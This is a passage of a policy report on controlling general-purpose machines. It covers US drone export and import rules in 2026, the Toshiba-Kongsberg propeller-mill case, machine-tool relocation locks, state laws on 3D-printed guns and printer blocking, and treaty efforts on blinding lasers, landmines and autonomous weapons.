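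Lawyers disagree about the last row. The January text in the Federal Register (2026) applies Column 1, the stricter of two sets of national security controls, to everything in the drone entry except the group with less than an hour's endurance. Wilson Sonsini, an American law firm, says drones with longer endurance still need a licence for all but the same three countries after August. A summary on Mondaq puts them under the looser Column 2, which would exempt dozens more countries. Column 1 fits the January text better, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) describes the August rule as raising the threshold and mentions no relaxation above it.

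The Commerce Department loosened the controls mainly because the old thresholds no longer separated sensitive drones from ordinary ones. According to DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026), the department found that knowledge of how to build drones that fly for over an hour had spread worldwide, with universities teaching it openly and open-source communities sharing it. The department also worried that licensing encouraged foreign partners to buy from America's competitors, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* (2026) explains.

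It is less clear how much the old rules cost American companies. The department expected the January change to reduce licence applications by 30 a year, according to the Federal Register. Perhaps few American drones were affected, or perhaps the need for a licence had discouraged companies from seeking foreign customers. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements For Certain Civil UAV Exports* (2026) notes that relatively few of the world's top drone makers are American, so US licensing rules would not have affected most of the drones on sale.

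### What the new rules still restrict

The 300-kilometre threshold remains. A drone that flies for two and a half hours at 120 kilometres per hour covers 300 kilometres, so it comes under missile controls even though its endurance is below three hours. Missile controls also cover a drone with a spraying system that holds more than 20 litres. Since January, a licence exception has let exporters send some of these drones to close allies, with notification and reporting requirements. The exception excludes any drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, the same test used in 1987.

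The August rule also kept strict controls on drones with certain thermal cameras, lasers, radar or navigation equipment, even if they can fly only briefly. The department feared that adversaries would buy "inexpensive, low-endurance drones" to obtain "high-performance, easily-removable payloads", according to the rule's text as quoted by Mondaq. Officials therefore consider a drone's most sensitive equipment as well as the aircraft. The same approach would suit a legged robot, because its camera could be harder to obtain than its legs.

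For cheaper drones, the department relies more on end-use controls. According to Wilson Sonsini, the August rule put some short-endurance drones on the list for the first time. An American company can now sell a two-hour drone to a Chinese farm without a licence, but it has to check that the farm isn't buying for the army, and it needs a licence if the buyer is a military user in China or several other countries. Military drones fall under a separate, stricter entry. If a company adds even one feature for a military customer that it wouldn't include for civilians, it should check whether that entry covers the drone.

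### Small drones become weapons

Armed groups began turning small civilian drones into weapons long before these changes. Islamic State preferred the Phantom, a hobby drone from the Chinese company DJI, according to Eurasia Review's *Off The Shelf*. Such drones cost a few hundred dollars and need little technical skill. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both armies have used cheap drones on a huge scale to find targets, drop explosives and crash into vehicles and soldiers. Some are commercial models, and workshops assemble many others from commercial parts.

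These small drones fall far below the threshold of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. But a pilot watching through a drone's camera can place a small explosive precisely enough to make up for its low weight. A threshold low enough to cover these drones would also have covered a vast number of cameras, toys and farm tools.

China makes most of the world's small drones, so its export rules could matter more than American ones. In September 2023, it began requiring export licences for certain drones and for some engines, cameras, lasers and radio equipment. It also put temporary controls on some consumer drones and banned exports of any other civilian drone for military use. A year later, it ended the temporary controls but kept the ban on exports for military use and tightened the rules on sensitive equipment, including infrared cameras and lasers that mark targets.

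China therefore already had much the same arrangement that the United States would adopt in 2026, with few limits on ordinary drones and stricter ones on sensitive payloads and military buyers. These rules have been hard to enforce, and both sides in the war in Ukraine have continued to obtain Chinese drone parts, often through intermediaries. A motor or flight controller looks the same whether it is going to a hobby shop or a weapons workshop, and the first buyer may not know where it will end up.

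### Identifying drones and keeping them out

Governments and manufacturers have also tried to control drones after their sale. One method is remote identification, the radio equivalent of a number plate. The American aviation regulator began enforcing its remote identification rules in March 2024. Most drones that need registration must broadcast an identifying number and their position, height and speed. They must also broadcast the operator's location or, if they use an add-on transmitter, their takeoff location. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the signal, but only the authorities can match the number to the owner's registration.

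Broadcast identification mainly helps against careless pilots. Police who find a drone over a stadium can use its signal to locate the operator and ask for an explanation. A determined attacker can switch off the transmitter or build a drone without one. The system may still help a little, because a silent drone stands out if most others identify themselves, but police would need radar or another sensor to notice it.

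Geofencing uses software to keep a drone out of certain places. DJI's drones checked their location by satellite against a map and wouldn't take off in restricted zones, such as those around major airports, unless the pilot got permission to unlock them. American law didn't require geofencing. In January 2025, DJI replaced most of the restrictions in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss. The company said responsibility belonged with the operator, in line with the regulator's approach.

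DJI's flight restrictions probably prevented many accidental flights near airports, though skilled users had found ways around them. Because the restrictions were only software, DJI could remove them from drones people already owned. A robot manufacturer that voluntarily programs its machines to stay away from schools or refineries could remove those limits just as easily. A legal requirement would stop the manufacturer from removing them, but owners who knew how could still bypass them.

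### Closing the American market

The United States restricted drone imports even as it made exporting drones easier. In December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission, which approves radio equipment, added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its list of equipment it considers a security risk. This effectively bars imports of new models without an exemption, according to Cozen O'Connor. The commission didn't ban models it had already approved, and owners could keep flying their drones. Vertical Aviation International's *Drone tariffs kick off this week* reports that in 2026 the commission proposed separate restrictions on "military-grade" drones, which also wouldn't stop people from using equipment they owned.

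On 13 August 2026, the day the new export rule took effect, President Trump announced tariffs on imported drones. From September, importers had to pay 100 percent on drones weighing more than 25 kilograms at take-off and on any with thermal cameras, and 25 percent on most lighter ones. Importers pay less on products from several allies if almost all of the critical components come from those allies or the United States.

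The stated reasons included American dependence on foreign parts and the risk that factory-installed software would send data abroad and operators couldn't stop it. An import restriction can reduce both risks, and in July 2026 Washington extended the idea to Chinese robots. But an import restriction doesn't stop the owner of an American drone from arming it. DLA Piper also describes a scheme that reduces tariffs for companies that invest in American factories. That makes sense as a way to build up domestic production, but a company's promise to build a factory doesn't make the drones it imports any less likely to send data abroad.

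### Which measures kept their effect

The thresholds for endurance and wind gusts lasted only while few companies could make drones that exceeded them. Once many foreign companies could, an American licence requirement mostly affected American sellers. Three-hour flights will probably become ordinary too as batteries and engines improve. A limit on a robot's lifting strength or battery life would have the same weakness, so regulators would need to compare it regularly with what foreign companies sell.

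The 500-kilogram and 300-kilometre test has lasted better for missiles than for large drones, perhaps because missiles have no mass market. American governments weakened the test for large drones step by step, without persuading the other members to change it.

According to Eurasia Review, armed groups still can't obtain large stealth combat drones because of the aircraft's cost and complexity as well as legal restrictions. Export controls therefore explain only part of their absence. The American reinterpretations of 2020 and January 2025 kept the ban on exporting factories for Category I systems. The ban has a strong rationale, since a country that buys a factory can make hundreds of drones and sell them. But it binds only the regime's members, which don't include China.

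Controls on sensitive payloads look more durable than controls on the aircraft, because a good thermal camera or navigation unit is harder to replace than a plastic frame with four rotors. Payload controls can keep advanced sensors from an adversary, but a cheap drone with an ordinary camera and a small explosive needs none of the restricted equipment.

End-use controls apply to cheap drones as well as expensive ones and don't become outdated when batteries improve. They work best when the exporter knows its customer, as a company selling a few expensive surveying drones usually does. They work much less well for a hobby drone that has passed through three resellers.

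## What do machine tools and 3D printers show about controlling general-purpose machines?

A milling machine cuts metal into whatever shape its program describes, so the same machine can make ship's propellers and missile parts. A 3D printer builds objects in layers, often from plastic, and can make a shelf bracket or part of a gun. Western governments restricted exports of the better milling machines during the Cold War and still do. American states have only recently tried to control what printers make. Both machines are like robots in that a file determines what they do while the hardware stays the same.

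### Axes and accuracy

A milling machine cuts away metal by pressing a spinning cutter against a block. On a computer numerical control (CNC) machine, a program directs the motors that move the cutter or the block. Each independent direction of movement is an axis. Three axes (left and right, forward and back, up and down) are enough to make a flat plate with holes in it. A propeller blade twists along its length, so the cutter also has to tilt to follow the surface, which requires two rotating axes, for a total of five. The controller has to coordinate all five at once to avoid leaving ridges on the blade.

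The first international controls on these machines came from the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), a group of Western countries, later joined by Japan, that restricted sales to communist countries from 1950. CoCom had no treaty, partly because several Western European governments feared a fight with the left at home if the arrangement became public, according to *Developments in 1988*, a legal commentary from Waseda University in Japan. Members agreed unanimously on secret lists of restricted goods and enforced them through their own laws. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) cites a former Pentagon official's complaint that CoCom had about a dozen permanent staff and copied its reports on a hand-cranked machine.

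In the early 1980s, CoCom prohibited sales to the Soviet bloc of machine tools with three or more independent axes, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). The number of axes indicates how complicated a shape a machine can cut, but not how precisely. Accuracy is a useful second test because it affects whether a part will work in a jet engine or a centrifuge, and a technician can measure it. CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Wassenaar's controls consider both the number of axes that can move at once and the machine's precision. The precision threshold is around a thousandth of a millimetre for small machines and looser for large ones.

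In the 2010s, Wassenaar's members also switched the main test of precision for most machine tools from positioning accuracy to repeatability, which measures how much a machine's stopping point varies when it repeats the same move. Suppose a controller tells a machine to stop at 100 millimetres, and on three attempts it stops at 100.009, 100.010 and 100.011. Its positioning error is about 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), but the stops are within 2 micrometres of one another. The owner can correct the constant error by having the software subtract 10 micrometres each time. The remaining scatter comes largely from the bearings, screws and frame, and software can't easily remove it. A threshold based on repeatability is therefore harder to get around with new software, and regulators who want a control parameter for robots should probably look for one that is similarly hard to get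 around.

### The entry for robots

Export control lists that follow Wassenaar already have an entry for robots, 2B007. *Classification Details*, which reproduces part of the American list, shows that the entry covers robots with any of several narrow characteristics, plus controllers and end-effectors "specially designed" for them. The robot must be specially designed to meet safety standards for places with explosive munitions, to withstand radiation that would ruin ordinary electronics, or to operate more than 30,000 metres above the ground.

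A humanoid that sorts parcels has none of these characteristics, however capable its AI model is. Older versions of the entry also covered robots that could analyse a scene in three dimensions and rewrite their own programs in real time, which nearly describes embodied AI. Members later deleted that line, presumably because ordinary industrial robots could do this by then.

### Nine axes sold as two

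The best-known violation of the machine-tool controls grew out of a Soviet effort to make submarines quieter. A turning propeller causes pressure changes in the water that listening equipment can pick up from far away. Wrubel writes that an American spy ring led by John Walker warned Moscow how well the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by this noise. Soviet buyers then looked for machines that could cut smoother propellers.

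They approached Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company in which Toshiba Corporation held just over half the shares. In 1981, it agreed to sell four propeller mills for $17.4 million. King's College London describes each mill as two storeys high, weighing more than 220 tonnes, with room for a propeller about nine metres across. Each had nine axes, because it worked as a pair of five-axis machines that shared one axis. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the numerical controllers and the software for designing propellers. C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, brokered the sale.

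Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a different model, with only two axes, for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. According to the Tokyo District Court's *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988), the company exported the machine with a two-axis controller that it had secretly designed to be converted in the Soviet Union. The ministry certified that the machine fell outside the restrictions. The court observed that ministry officials normally assumed application forms were true. Kongsberg gave the Norwegian authorities a similar account of its controllers.

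The mills left Japan between December 1982 and June 1983 and went to a shipyard in Leningrad. A second order, for four five-axis mills disguised as drilling machines, brought in another $10.7 million. When Soviet engineers complained about the first machines, Toshiba Machine sent them 12 new cutter heads and modified software for free. An employee of another trading company carried the software to Moscow in a handbag without knowing the circumstances.

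Accounts of the discovery differ. Japanese officials said that Kazuo Kumagai, who ran the Moscow office of a small trading firm involved, threatened to expose the deal unless somebody paid him. When nobody did, he wrote to CoCom in December 1985. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from clues. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's personal account, records that Japan rejected American allegations twice in 1986, the second time using information from Toshiba. The Tokyo court found that those involved had by then agreed to destroy documents and give the ministry a false report. Norway started a serious investigation in early 1987, and Japan admitted the violation a few months later, after the American press published the story.

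By then, the three-year limit for prosecuting the sale of the mills had passed, so prosecutors could charge Toshiba Machine only over the cutter heads and the software. The court gave two employees suspended prison sentences and fined the company 2 million yen (about $15,700, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*), less than a thousandth of the price of the mills.

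Other penalties were far heavier. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which King's College London values at over $100 million. Toshiba Corporation's chairman and president resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager, and the US Congress passed sanctions against the firms in 1988. Japan also raised the maximum prison term for such offences from three years to five and planned to increase its export inspectors from 34 to 80. A State Department spokeswoman said Norway's inquiry had revealed a "well-established pattern" of Western firms helping Soviet buyers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*.

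### Did the mills make submarines quieter?

One Pentagon official estimated that the sale had advanced Soviet propeller development by seven to ten years and would cost the United States $25 billion to $30 billion in new submarine detection. Senator Jesse Helms claimed that NATO could hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away before the sale but from only 10 miles away afterwards. King's College London reports damage estimates from $1 billion to $100 billion, a range so wide that nobody can have had a reliable way to measure the damage.

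The Tokyo court found no proof that the sale had interfered with international peace and security. Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reports Toshiba's claim that the Soviet Union already had similar equipment from France. Only two of the nine-axis machines were installed by December 1983, so they can't have quietened submarines that entered service before then. An opinion article, Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Sales and the Soviets*, replied that Toshiba had admitted selling the technology as early as 1974 and that the Soviets could have been using it by 1981. If so, the nine-axis sale made less difference, because the Soviets already had the technology they needed.

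According to Wrubel, American officials came to believe that the Soviets used the five-axis mills for submarine propellers and the nine-axis ones for aircraft carriers, a detail that most retellings leave out. The largest damage estimates came from people with a stake in them. The CIA officer wrote that many in the Defense Department used and leaked the intelligence to argue for more spending on submarines. The mills probably helped, since the Soviet buyers went to great trouble to get them, but nobody has shown that they gave the Soviets a decade of progress.

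It is much clearer that the licence failed, because Japanese officials approved one configuration and engineers changed it after delivery. A robot maker could do the same by shipping a strong body with a restricted AI model and supplying a less restricted one later. Missile-control officials partly avoid this problem by rating a drone on what its body can do without software restrictions.

### Western machines in Russian weapons plants

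Russia still depends heavily on foreign machine tools to make weapons. *War Machine* (2024), by the American research group C4ADS, counts this among the Russian defence industry's greatest vulnerabilities. The Ukrainian think tank StateWatch reports in *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025) that military intelligence officers identified 1,400 Western machine tools at 160 Russian weapons plants. About 80 percent had probably arrived before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which would leave roughly 280 that arrived afterwards, despite much tighter restrictions.

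Russia imported over 15,000 CNC machine tools worth $1.42 billion between January 2021 and July 2023, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russia circumvents Western sanctions for production of military technology by importing equipment*. This total calls for caution because more than a year of that period came before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Only 3,160 of the machines cost over $100,000, so many of the rest may have been fairly basic.

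Ukrainska Pravda's *Machine tools for war* (2026) traces some machines to a plant in Pleszew, Poland, that belongs to the German-Japanese company DMG Mori. Customs data indicated that at least $1.2 million worth of equipment from the plant reached Russia between the start of the full-scale war and the end of November 2024. Reporters for VSquare (2026) tested the controls by trying to get a machine from Pleszew to Russia through a Turkish intermediary, and concluded that the sanctions were easy to evade. Russian weapons makers rarely import anything themselves, according to Militarnyi's *Turkish Intermediaries Facilitate Supply of European Machine Tools to Russia’s Defense Industry* (2026). They buy from small private firms that can be replaced when a government sanctions one.

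The controller looks like a better chokepoint than the machine, because most countries rely on a few suppliers for controllers, including Siemens of Germany and Fanuc of Japan. But StateWatch reports that machines with Siemens and Fanuc controllers were still appearing in Russian factories in 2025 and 2026. Russia is also making more of its own lathes. A buyer with state backing can therefore still get some of the machines it wants. This evidence doesn't show how many machines Russia would have bought without the controls, so the controls may still have had some effect.

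### Machines that stop when someone moves them

Some manufacturers build a restriction into the machine itself. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024) warns owners that a relocation detection system will stop the machine from operating if someone moves it or if it vibrates too much. DMG Mori told Militarnyi that it had fitted a similar system to every machine worldwide since the start of 2024. The company's *Export control* page says the system is meant to prevent military use after an unauthorised sale or after a bankruptcy, when the customer whom officials approved no longer decides where the machine goes.

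The lock appears to be an industry practice rather than a general legal duty. Japan's government relies on written assurances from foreign buyers about how they will use a machine and whether they will pass it on. These assurances last until the buyer uses up or scraps the machine, according to guidance from the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (2024). The lock makes it harder to break them unnoticed, because a buyer who has moved the machine may need the supplier's help to restart it.

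Little public evidence shows how well this works. The Polish customs data cover only the first 11 months after DMG Mori made the system standard, and investigators have counted machines that arrived in Russia rather than machines that failed to start there. DMG Mori says it can't track older machines that lack the system. Most of the Western machines in Russian weapons plants probably arrived before 2022, so a lock introduced in 2024 could not have affected them.

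Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has argued that manufacturers can remotely shut down modern technology once it reaches sanctioned territory, according to Militarnyi's *Blood on the Blueprints*. Remote shutdown could also stop a machine that hasn't moved but whose owner has started using it to make weapons. But it would let the manufacturer, or anyone who hacked its systems, stop factories around the world. Vermeer and colleagues fear the same kind of attack on robots.

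### Guns as files

In 2013, the American group Defense Distributed published files for the Liberator, a mostly plastic, 3D-printable pistol. The US State Department ordered the group to take the files down, saying that posting them online exported weapons data to foreigners. Defense Distributed sued in 2015 and argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected its files. In 2016, an appeals court refused to suspend the restriction while the case continued.

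The first Trump administration settled in 2018 and agreed to let the group publish. Several states then sued the administration, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the release. In 2020, the government transferred control of most gun files to the Commerce Department, which requires a licence to post a file online if it is ready to run on a printer or CNC machine and would produce a gun's frame, its receiver or a complete gun. Another appeals court allowed the transfer in 2021 because it found that Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions. These appeals were decided on other grounds and didn't settle whether a gun file is protected speech. Copies of the Liberator files circulated throughout.

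Colorado, Maine, New Jersey, New York, Virginia and Washington have since tightened their laws on printed guns or guns without serial numbers, all in 2026, according to News From The States' *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms*. Washington's law prohibits the unlawful manufacture of guns with printers or CNC mills and restricts distribution of the files for making them, according to Townhall's *This State Just Passed Another Law Infringing on the Second Amendment* (2026), a hostile account that quotes the law's supporters at length.

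### Printers that refuse

New York went further in May 2026 with a law that could require 3D printers to block designs for gun parts. According to PBS's *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns*, software would compare each design with a digital library of gun parts and reject anything too similar. Experts have to develop standards first, so the requirement wouldn't apply before 2029.

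California followed in September, but its law may never take full effect. Officials must wait for ASTM International, a private standards body, to publish a standard for the blocking technology, then decide whether the standard shows that the technology is feasible. After that, they have two years to write the detailed rules, and the sales restriction begins a year later. If a standard were ready for the first check in July 2027 and officials took all the time allowed, the restriction would start in mid-2030. If no standard appears by July 2029, they can stop checking. Legislators dropped penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and an exemption for industrial printers (*California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law*, 2026). People can keep using the printers they already own (Udinmwen, 2026, *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*).

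Supporters point to the growth of untraceable guns. Police reported recovering about 1,600 privately made guns in crimes in 2017 and almost 27,500 in 2023, according to PBS, though the Justice Department's count doesn't separate printed guns from other kinds. Osman Salahuddin, who sponsored Washington's law, argues that nobody should be able to avoid a background check by downloading a file. Blocking could stop a curious teenager even if it didn't stop a skilled gunmaker. It could also spread beyond the two states through the market. Syracuse Law Review's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* expects manufacturers to add the technology to all their printers if both New York and California require it.

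Critics doubt that it can work. The security expert Schneier, in *3D Printer Surveillance*, compares it to copy protection for music and films, which also tries to stop a general-purpose computer from doing one thing. Lieb (2026), in *‘It’s not going to work’*, reports further objections about privacy and constitutional rights. Udinmwen warns that the software could mistake ordinary machine parts for gun components, since guns contain similar tubes, springs and levers.

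Even a very good detector would often block harmless objects, because so few print jobs are for guns. Suppose the printers in a state run a million jobs a month, of which 100 are gun parts. A detector that catches 95 percent of the gun parts and wrongly flags only one in a thousand other jobs would block 95 gun parts and about 1,000 harmless objects. More than nine in ten of the people it stopped would have done nothing wrong. Many of them might tolerate that if the printer only refused the job and let them appeal, but the same error rate would be very hard to defend if the printer reported them to the police.

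### Limits inside a robot

A robot would be harder to restrict in this way than a printer. A printer receives a complete design before it starts, so software can check the whole shape first. A robot with a general AI model works out its movements as it goes, from what its cameras show. The same push can close a car door or knock someone down the stairs, and software that checked movements against a list of forbidden ones could not tell the two apart without also taking the surroundings into account.

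Relocation detection is more promising because it depends only on whether the machine has moved. Owners rarely move a milling machine, so any movement is worth investigating. A legged robot moves all day, so it would need a boundary instead, and could stop if it left a site that its owner had registered. It could also stop if someone attached an unapproved device to its mounting point. The law would also have to prevent manufacturers from removing the boundary later, as DJI did with most of its drones' flight restrictions in the United States.

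Where possible, the limit should be in the hardware. A small motor keeps a robot arm weak whatever software the robot runs, but a strong arm limited only by software is much like Toshiba's nine-axis mill with its two-axis controller. A limit inside the AI model is weaker still if an owner can replace the model with a copy that lacks it. However, hardware limits also rule out good uses, because a robot too weak to hurt anyone is too weak to lift a patient out of bed.

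Governments have a better chance of acting in time with robots than they had with machine tools. The locks on milling machines came after decades of sales, and California's law doesn't apply to existing printers. Humanoid sales are still in the tens of thousands, so a requirement that began in the next few years could cover most of the humanoids that will ever exist. Manufacturers could also add some limits to existing robots through software updates.

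However, a mistaken refusal could do more damage in a robot than in a printer, where wrongly rejecting a bracket wastes an afternoon. A robot that locks its joints halfway down a staircase while carrying a washing machine could crush the person below it, so regulators would have to specify how a robot should stop as well as when.

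## Can states ban a use instead of a machine?

Export licences, import bans and built-in locks are all meant to keep a machine away from people who might misuse it. States can instead leave a technology on sale and prohibit certain uses of it. The chemical weapons ban does this, with inspectors to check on industry. Two treaties from the 1990s, on lasers designed to blind people and on anti-personnel mines, also impose bans but have no inspectorate, and they have fared very differently.

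### Lasers that blind

By the 1980s, armies used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, as did hospitals and factories for their own work. A laser strong enough for some of these jobs can also burn a retina. Sweden pressed for a ban on deliberate blinding, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) brought together eye doctors, lawyers and soldiers to study the effects of blinding lasers. By 1995, a Chinese state company was advertising a portable laser that could damage eyes, and the US Army was close to buying a similar weapon.

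That October, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, adopted a protocol that prohibits using or transferring laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Rangefinders remain legal even if they blind someone by accident, though armies must take feasible precautions to prevent this. Dazzlers, which briefly overwhelm a person's sight, also remain legal.

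The protocol required armies to give up very little. Hardly anyone had blinding lasers yet, there were other ways to stop an enemy soldier, and commanders didn't want their own troops to come home blind. The Pentagon cancelled its programme the same month. More than 100 countries have since joined, including the United States, Russia and China, and no army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale. There have been smaller disputes, such as in 2018, when the United States complained that lasers from near China's base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two American airmen. China denied this.

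### Mines, without the great powers

Anti-personnel mines were much harder to ban because armies had already laid millions of them. Members of the same convention tightened its rules on mines in 1996 but couldn't agree on a ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to sign a ban in Ottawa before the end of 1997. Countries that wanted only restrictions could stay away. The United States failed to get the exceptions it wanted, including one for mines in Korea, but it couldn't block the treaty because delegates at the final negotiations in Oslo could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote. In December 1997, 122 countries signed.

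The Mine Ban Treaty prohibits its members from making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines, as well as using them. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten. They have destroyed more than 55 million mines, but the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

The treaty has since lost members because Russia never joined. Russian forces laid mines across Ukraine after the 2022 invasion, and several of Russia's neighbours concluded that they had given up a weapon their most likely enemy still used. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February, leaving about 160 members. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and a country at war can't complete a withdrawal until the war ends.

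The Ottawa approach still achieved something despite the withdrawals, since the destroyed mines can't injure anyone. But members kept to the treaty best where they didn't expect to need mines. The laser protocol hasn't been tested in the same way, because no country seems to think it would lose a war for lack of blinding lasers.

### A weapon defined by who picks the target

The landmine treaty allows a Claymore, which sprays steel balls in one direction, if a soldier sets it off with a switch. It bans the same device if a tripwire sets it off, in which case nobody decides whom to hit.

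Diplomats define autonomous weapons in a similar way. A person activates the weapon, which then selects a target and attacks without anyone approving the strike. According to Anews, the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, when or where. A drone that a pilot aims by remote control isn't autonomous by this definition, and an autonomous weapon doesn't have to contain AI.

The convention's members began discussing these weapons in 2014 and later handed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), treats a weapon and the technology working with it as a single system. Under the draft, that system is autonomous if it can find, choose and attack a target by itself. The group held 30 days of formal meetings over three years and adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the United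 Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

Shortly before that, the group's Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, explained that members should read the definition in terms of what a system "is capable of". The group had rejected proposals based on a system's purpose or main function, according to a United Nations transcript. The definition can exclude a weapon that attacks only a particular enemy formation that soldiers have picked out, but it covers a weapon that chooses its own targets from a category they give it.

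The laser protocol applies only to weapons specifically designed to blind, but a manufacturer couldn't escape the autonomous weapons definition by saying it had designed an armed robot mainly for guard duty. But a software update could turn a remotely operated gun into an autonomous weapon without any visible change. An inspector would have to examine the software to tell, and Turkey has already put on record that nothing in the text should require countries to share source code or training data.

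### Is existing law enough?

The laws of war already require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions. Supporters of a treaty doubt that a commander can meet these requirements with a weapon whose effects are hard to predict. The ICRC wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. Before the November 2026 conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate such rules, before armies come to depend on the weapons. Austria worries that without new rules, each country will interpret the existing law in its own way.

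Russia told the other members in September that existing law fully covers weapons with AI and that it saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions. It accepts that humans must keep control but wants each state to decide how. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, but gave no evidence in its statement. India warned against stigmatising new technology. The United States wanted more time to work out how existing rules apply, and proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about their practice.

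Opponents of a specific rule on autonomous weapons are right that letting a machine-gun robot loose in a crowded market would be illegal today. But lawyers disagree about harder cases, such as a drone that hunts for tanks over a half-abandoned village. The laws of war already prohibited weapons that caused unnecessary suffering, but governments disagreed about whether blinding lasers qualified until the protocol settled the matter. A specific rule on autonomous weapons could do the same, even if it added little to the general principles. The real obstacle is probably that it would also take away options some armies want.

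### What Geneva agreed in November 2026

The convention's review conference, held about every five years, met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and finished before dawn on 21 November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

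The conference instead gave the experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 they are to recommend what legal form the instrument should take. Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* reports that the conference's president, Julien Thöni, said members would decide at the end whether the text should be binding, non-binding or a mixture.

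This mandate goes slightly further than the experts' previous one, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). They now have to write the instrument itself. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. But Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International described it as "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to Alabama Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

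### What one objection can do

The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so a single country can stop a proposal that all the others support. States that want a treaty therefore have to offer something that the most reluctant member prefers to no agreement. Russia is content with existing law, so it loses little if talks collapse, and the others have little to bargain with.

Members can also use procedure to block progress. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how Russia refused to confirm the rules for the 2024 annual meeting unless observers faced restrictions, so the meeting went ahead informally. The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure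 led to the cancellation of several formal sessions in November 2026, and members never carried out the review of the convention they had met to conduct.

The need for unanimity had already weakened the experts' report. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing the draft and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

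Other countries besides Russia resisted a treaty. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, relaying The Guardian, reports that South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement. It also reports that European and NATO countries were willing to support a new protocol, so positions were either shifting or unclear. It lists China among the countries that expressed support or openness. Some governments may have found Russia's loud objections convenient.

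The consensus rule can't be the whole explanation, because states adopted the blinding laser protocol under the same convention and the same rule. None of the major military powers needed blinding lasers, but several of them are building autonomous weapons and expect to need them.

Supporters could negotiate by themselves outside the convention, as states did on mines in 1997 and on cluster munitions in 2008. In a UN General Assembly committee in October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, and the Assembly could host the talks. The Ottawa treaty on mines took 14 months from invitation to signature. According to RBC-Ukraine, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch made a similar point in Geneva when she rejected an American proposal to spend five years on the work.

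South Africa wants negotiations but warned against moving them elsewhere, because only the convention brings all the main military powers together. A treaty without those powers could still discourage companies and smaller armies from adopting the weapons. But the withdrawals from the mine ban treaty suggest that members might leave if they felt threatened. A member that expected to face swarms of Russian autonomous drones would have the same reason to leave as Finland had. Its reason might even be stronger, since an army can replace a minefield with other defences more easily than it can make up for reacting only as fast as a human operator.

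### Police, criminals and accidents

The convention covers armed conflict, so even a strong protocol would not apply to most robots or their owners. In July 2016, police in Dallas attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it towards a gunman who had killed five officers, and detonated the explosives. No treaty on autonomous weapons would have applied, both because there was no war and because officers controlled the robot throughout.

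Domestic law on police robots varies from place to place. A 2021 California law requires police forces to get approval from local politicians for military-style equipment. In November 2022, San Francisco's board of supervisors voted under that law to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed itself a week later after protests. North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015 but allowed less lethal ones. Elsewhere, police may be bound only by the general law on when officers can use deadly force.

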